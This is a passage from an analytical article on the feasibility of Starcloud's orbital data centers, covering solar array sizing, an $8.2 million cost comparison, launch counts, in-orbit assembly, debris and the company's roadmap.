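To get 5 gigawatts from the smaller array, Starcloud would need to convert 57% of the sunlight into electricity, which no existing solar cell can do. The founders' own assumptions also yield slightly less than 5 gigawatts, and reaching that output under them would require an array about 4.3 kilometers on a side. With Turyshev's allowances for pumps, conversion losses and aging, delivering 5 gigawatts to the chips throughout the structure's life would require an array about 5.6 kilometers on a side.

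### The $8.2 million comparison

Feilden and colleagues compared the cost of running a 40-megawatt cluster for ten years on the ground and in orbit.

| Item | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at 4 cents per kWh | $2 million for the solar array |
| Launch | none | $5 million for one flight |
| Power for chillers | $7 million | no cost given |
| Water | 1.7 million tons, no cost given | none |
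| Building or satellite body | about the same | about the same |
| Backup power | $20 million | none |
| All other hardware | about the same | about the same |
| Radiation shielding | none | $1.2 million |
| **Total of the priced items** | **$167 million** | **$8.2 million** |

The $8.2 million therefore covers only part of the cost of a data center in orbit. It leaves out the computers, which would cost about $1.3 billion at Nishball and colleagues' $32 million per megawatt, and the cost of building the radiators. Most of the claimed saving comes from electricity.

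The launch price is $5 million for 100 tons, or $50 per kilogram, but Feilden and colleagues use about $30 per kilogram to calculate the shielding's launch cost. Correcting this would add only $0.8 million, but the shielding's weight is a serious problem. At one kilogram per kilowatt, it would weigh 40 tons. The thin solar cells the founders propose produce about 1,000 watts per kilogram, so 40 megawatts of them would weigh another 40 tons. That leaves 20 tons for the container, the radiators and 300 racks. A standard Nvidia rack of this type weighs about 1.4 tons, so 300 would weigh about 420 tons.

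Launching everything at once would require 400 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX plans 70 kilowatts per ton for its own AI satellite, and Starcloud-3 is supposed to reach 67. Elsewhere in the white paper, the founders expect the panels and radiators to need about as many launches as the computers. A second launch would raise the total cost to $13.2 million.

The $8.2 million comes to about $205,000 per megawatt. Johnston's 2026 figure, which he gave to McKinsey, is under $5 million per megawatt, or up to 24 times as much. Launch costs make a better comparison because the two totals cover different things. The white paper allows $125,000 per megawatt for launch, while launching Starcloud-3 would cost $7.5 million per megawatt at Johnston's break-even price of $500 per kilogram. The launch cost is 60 times as high because the price per kilogram is ten times higher and the satellite weighs six times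 as much per megawatt.

Johnston still shares some of the white paper's optimism. He told Sequoia Capital that energy in orbit would eventually cost "much lower than half a cent" per kilowatt-hour, including launch. Over five years, half a cent per kilowatt-hour adds up to $219,000 per megawatt. To meet that price with a satellite as heavy per megawatt as Starcloud-3, launch would have to cost less than $15 per kilogram, even if the satellite were free.

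### One launch or 22

In mid-2025 the blogger angadh calculated in *Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre in One Starship* that the 40-megawatt cluster would need up to 22 Starship launches. Four would carry the solar panels, an estimate based on the solar arrays on the International Space Station. Another four would carry the radiators, and up to 14 would carry everything else.

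A common reply to such comparisons is that the station is old. In *Starclouds and Space Unicorns*, spacetimespod called it "disingenuous" to judge orbital data centers by technology from three decades ago. The company doesn't seem to have answered angadh directly, but Johnston made a similar point when he told McKinsey that Starcloud's radiators had a fraction of the mass and cost of the station's.

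This reply is weaker than it sounds. At 100 tons per launch, four launches for 40 megawatts means 100 watts per kilogram for the panels and the same for the radiators. That is slightly better than Forethought's estimate for the Starlink V3 array and nearly eight times better than its figure for the station's radiators. Radiators like the station's would need about 31 launches. Even the lightest panels and radiators Forethought considers, which nobody has flown at this scale, would together weigh about 320 tons and fill more than three launches.

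The other 14 launches are harder to justify. About 330 standard Nvidia racks would weigh 450 tons and take five launches, and Starcloud could remove much of that weight. In the Hacker News discussion of the critique, reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter objected that Starcloud would have no reason to launch unmodified racks. But angadh acknowledged that the estimate left out the heat pipes and the trusses that would hold the structure together. Another commenter pointed out that the white paper describes separate launches for the panels and radiators. The author answered, "please read Table 1", where the founders count only one launch.

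Launching 40 megawatts would certainly take more than one flight, though probably fewer than 22. The best evidence against a single launch comes from Starcloud. Johnston now expects ten megawatts per Starship flight, so 40 megawatts would take four flights, each carrying 150 tons. At 100 tons per flight, the lighter and heavier mass budgets for Starcloud-3 give six to eleven flights.

The price of each launch affects the cost comparison more than the exact number of launches. At $5 million each, 22 launches would bring the orbital total to about $113 million, still below the $167 million for the ground. With 22 launches, orbit would remain cheaper only up to a launch price of about $74 per kilogram, and with six, up to about $270. Both limits would be lower if the table included the cost of building the radiators.

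### Assembly in orbit

The International Space Station is the largest structure ever assembled in orbit and weighs about 420 tons. Andercot's *Do Orbital Data Centers Make Sense?* says it took a decade of shuttle flights, robotic arm work and spacewalks to build. IBM says the station's eight solar arrays generate enough power for about one AI rack. Andercot estimates that Starcloud's array would have 3,000 times the area of the station's panels. The ratio may be higher, at 6,400, since the station's original panels cover about 2,500 square meters.

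The white paper's launch count implies that Starcloud-4 would weigh up to 20,000 tons, nearly 50 times as much as the station. If it weighed as much per megawatt as Starcloud-3, it would weigh 75,000 tons. Feilden and colleagues thought that one rocket flying three times a day could launch it in two to three months, although they considered a gradual buildout more likely. At ten megawatts per flight, Johnston's current figure, it would take 500 launches, or more than five months at three a day.

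Robots have done much smaller jobs. In 2007 the US military's Orbital Express mission moved fuel, a battery and a computer between two satellites without astronauts. In 2022 China docked two large modules to the space station core it had launched the year before. In 2024 NASA canceled OSAM-1, a mission to refuel a satellite and assemble an antenna in orbit, after delays and rising costs. BCG rates in-orbit maintenance at 4 to 5 on the nine-point scale engineers use for a technology's maturity, and expects it to take more than ten years to reach 9.

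A space roboticist in the Hacker News discussion argued that repairing individual servers would require rails throughout the data center and robots that could also fix one another. Starcloud could avoid some of this difficulty by replacing whole containers, which requires only docking. But each container holds over $1 billion of computers, so Starcloud would probably leave failed chips in place until most of the others were obsolete.

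By a rough estimate, ten pieces of debris large enough to track cross each square kilometer every year at an altitude of 800 kilometers, so an array this wide would take dozens of hits a year unless it moved out of the way. Moving it could set kilometers of thin panel swaying. Feilden and colleagues note that small debris has done little harm to the station's solar arrays, but a fragment ten centimeters across could cut a truss or a coolant pipe. Scientific American reported that Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina, is wary of any data center with an array several kilometers wide.

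### A long-term aim

Press accounts usually present Starcloud-4 as the successor to Starcloud-3. 凤凰网's *17个月估值11亿美元，一家独角兽的豪赌* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, places the four designs on a single roadmap, with the 5-gigawatt structure last. But the naming isn't consistent, and a picture caption in Behind the Black's *A new startup proposes a giant 88,000 satellite data center constellation* uses "fourth generation" for the constellation.

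The structure looks more like a long-term aim than the next step after Starcloud-3. In the founders' launch post, *Data Centers in Space*, Starcloud planned to launch a "Hypercluster" once rockets like Starship entered commercial service. It now plans to launch Starcloud-3 at that point instead. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked whether the satellites would ever dock with one another, Johnston answered, "Eventually, yeah", but gave no date and said that only training a large model would require it. He expects fleets of robots to build large structures in space and thinks humanoid robots could maintain a docked data center.

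Starcloud-4 wouldn't add much scale either. The full constellation of Starcloud-3s would have 17.6 gigawatts of power, more than three times as much as Starcloud-4, and Starcloud could build it without learning to assemble anything in orbit. Flying thousands of Starcloud-3s would give the company experience with panels, radiators and mass production, but little with docking ports or a shared cooling system.

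The better argument for one structure is that Starcloud could replace worn-out computers without discarding everything else. Computers make up only 15 to 25% of Starcloud-3's estimated mass, yet the whole satellite has to burn up when they wear out. In the large structure, Starcloud could replace the containers and keep the power and cooling systems, which Feilden and colleagues expect to last about 15 years. That lifetime depends on solar cells that degrade very slowly. The founders cite losses of 0.15% a year, but at the 8% a year Forethought assumes for ordinary silicon, the array would produce less than a third of its original power after 15 years.
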